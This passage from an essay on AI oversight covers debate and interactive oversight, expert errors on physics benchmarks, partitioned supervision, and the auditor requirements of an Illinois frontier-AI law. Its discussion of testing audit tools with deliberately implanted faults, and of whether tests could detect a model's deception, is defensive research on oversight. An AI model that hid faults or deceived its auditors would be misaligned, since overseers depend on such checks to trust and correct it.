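A method that works with today's models may also stop working with stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 experiments that tested oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the model, but every method succeeded less often as the model became stronger.

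The newest studies still define success by comparison with experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures a method by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve when they supervise the same model. Researchers could adapt this to model internals by having lay people and trained auditors use an interpretability tool to examine both sound models and models with implanted faults. Comparing each group with a similar group that doesn't have the tool would show how much the tool helps. Because the researchers would know which faults they had implanted, they could score the results without relying on expert opinion.

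### When the model knows more than the expert

An expert's opinion is a poor standard once the model makes fewer mistakes than the expert. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems, with answers, from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers had initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and Astra was right in each case.

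*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by AI models on six widely used tests. Only 19 were real mistakes. In 194 cases, the question or its official answer was faulty, and in most of the rest, the grading system had rejected a correct answer, sometimes because it was in a different but equivalent form. On one of the tests, CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32% on 70 questions. After experts repaired or removed faulty questions, it scored 87.5% on the 54 that remained.

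These reviews can catch a wrong answer only when the model disagrees with it. For four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong. If the official answer was wrong and the model made the same mistake, nobody checked it. Chandra and colleagues also went back to the specialists only when Astra disagreed with them. An AI auditor trained on an expert's answers might share many of the expert's errors, so reviewers should also check a random sample of cases where the two agree.

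Experts still have a role, because the specialists in the physics results could find their own mistakes once somebody pointed out the disagreement. Researchers can therefore use experts to settle disagreements, rather than treating an expert's first answer as the truth, as long as the experts can follow the model's argument. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points to a further difficulty, the lack of known research on how people could oversee large volumes of AI-written code and experiments.

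Experts may also be able to rule out some answers without knowing the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgments to estimate how accurate a model is on questions that no single expert can answer. In the simplest case, each question has k options, and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones, picked at random. If the model chooses the ruled-out option in a share q of questions, its accuracy is

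A = 1 − (k − 1)q

With four options and a q of 5%, the estimated accuracy is 85%. For 400 questions, the standard error of this estimate would be about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for an estimate based on full answers. In an audit, a specialist in computer security might be able to rule out one explanation of a model's behaviour without knowing the true one. The method would give misleading results if experts tended to rule out only the most obviously wrong options.

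For many hidden faults, the best standard for checking evaluators' answers is knowledge of how the test case was made. Someone who implants a fault knows it is there, and researchers who edit a prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues did, can measure what changes. Neither method requires an expert who is cleverer than the model, though implanted faults may not resemble natural ones.

### What Illinois requires of auditors

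The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors from 2028. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York, the two states with similar laws, requires independent audits.

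An auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of such models. The law sets no minimum number of audits and requires no examination or level of accuracy. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

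The law mainly concerns a different skill from the one measured in model-auditing experiments. The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework, made the required reports, and set up adequate internal controls. A company could do all of this and still release a model with a hidden fault that its tests had missed. An accountant might be well qualified to notice a missing risk assessment but be unable to judge whether the tests behind an existing one could have detected deception. Kahneman and Klein's term "fractionated expertise" describes this problem well.

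In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out that no licence, register or professional board exists for auditing AI developers. They argue that accounting firms understand compliance audits but would have to acquire expertise in AI models, while specialist laboratories have that expertise but test models instead of certifying compliance. Both helped found a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a new profession. They also overstate one obstacle when they write that the law forbids auditors to have research relationships with developers. The law forbids financial interests, which a research relationship need not involve.

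The law requires that auditors have access to all the materials they reasonably need, but does not specifically mention model weights or activations. Their report must describe their methods and list everyone who took part, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. An audit firm could state in that report how many planted faults its staff found in blind tests and how many sound models they wrongly flagged, but the law does not require such tests.
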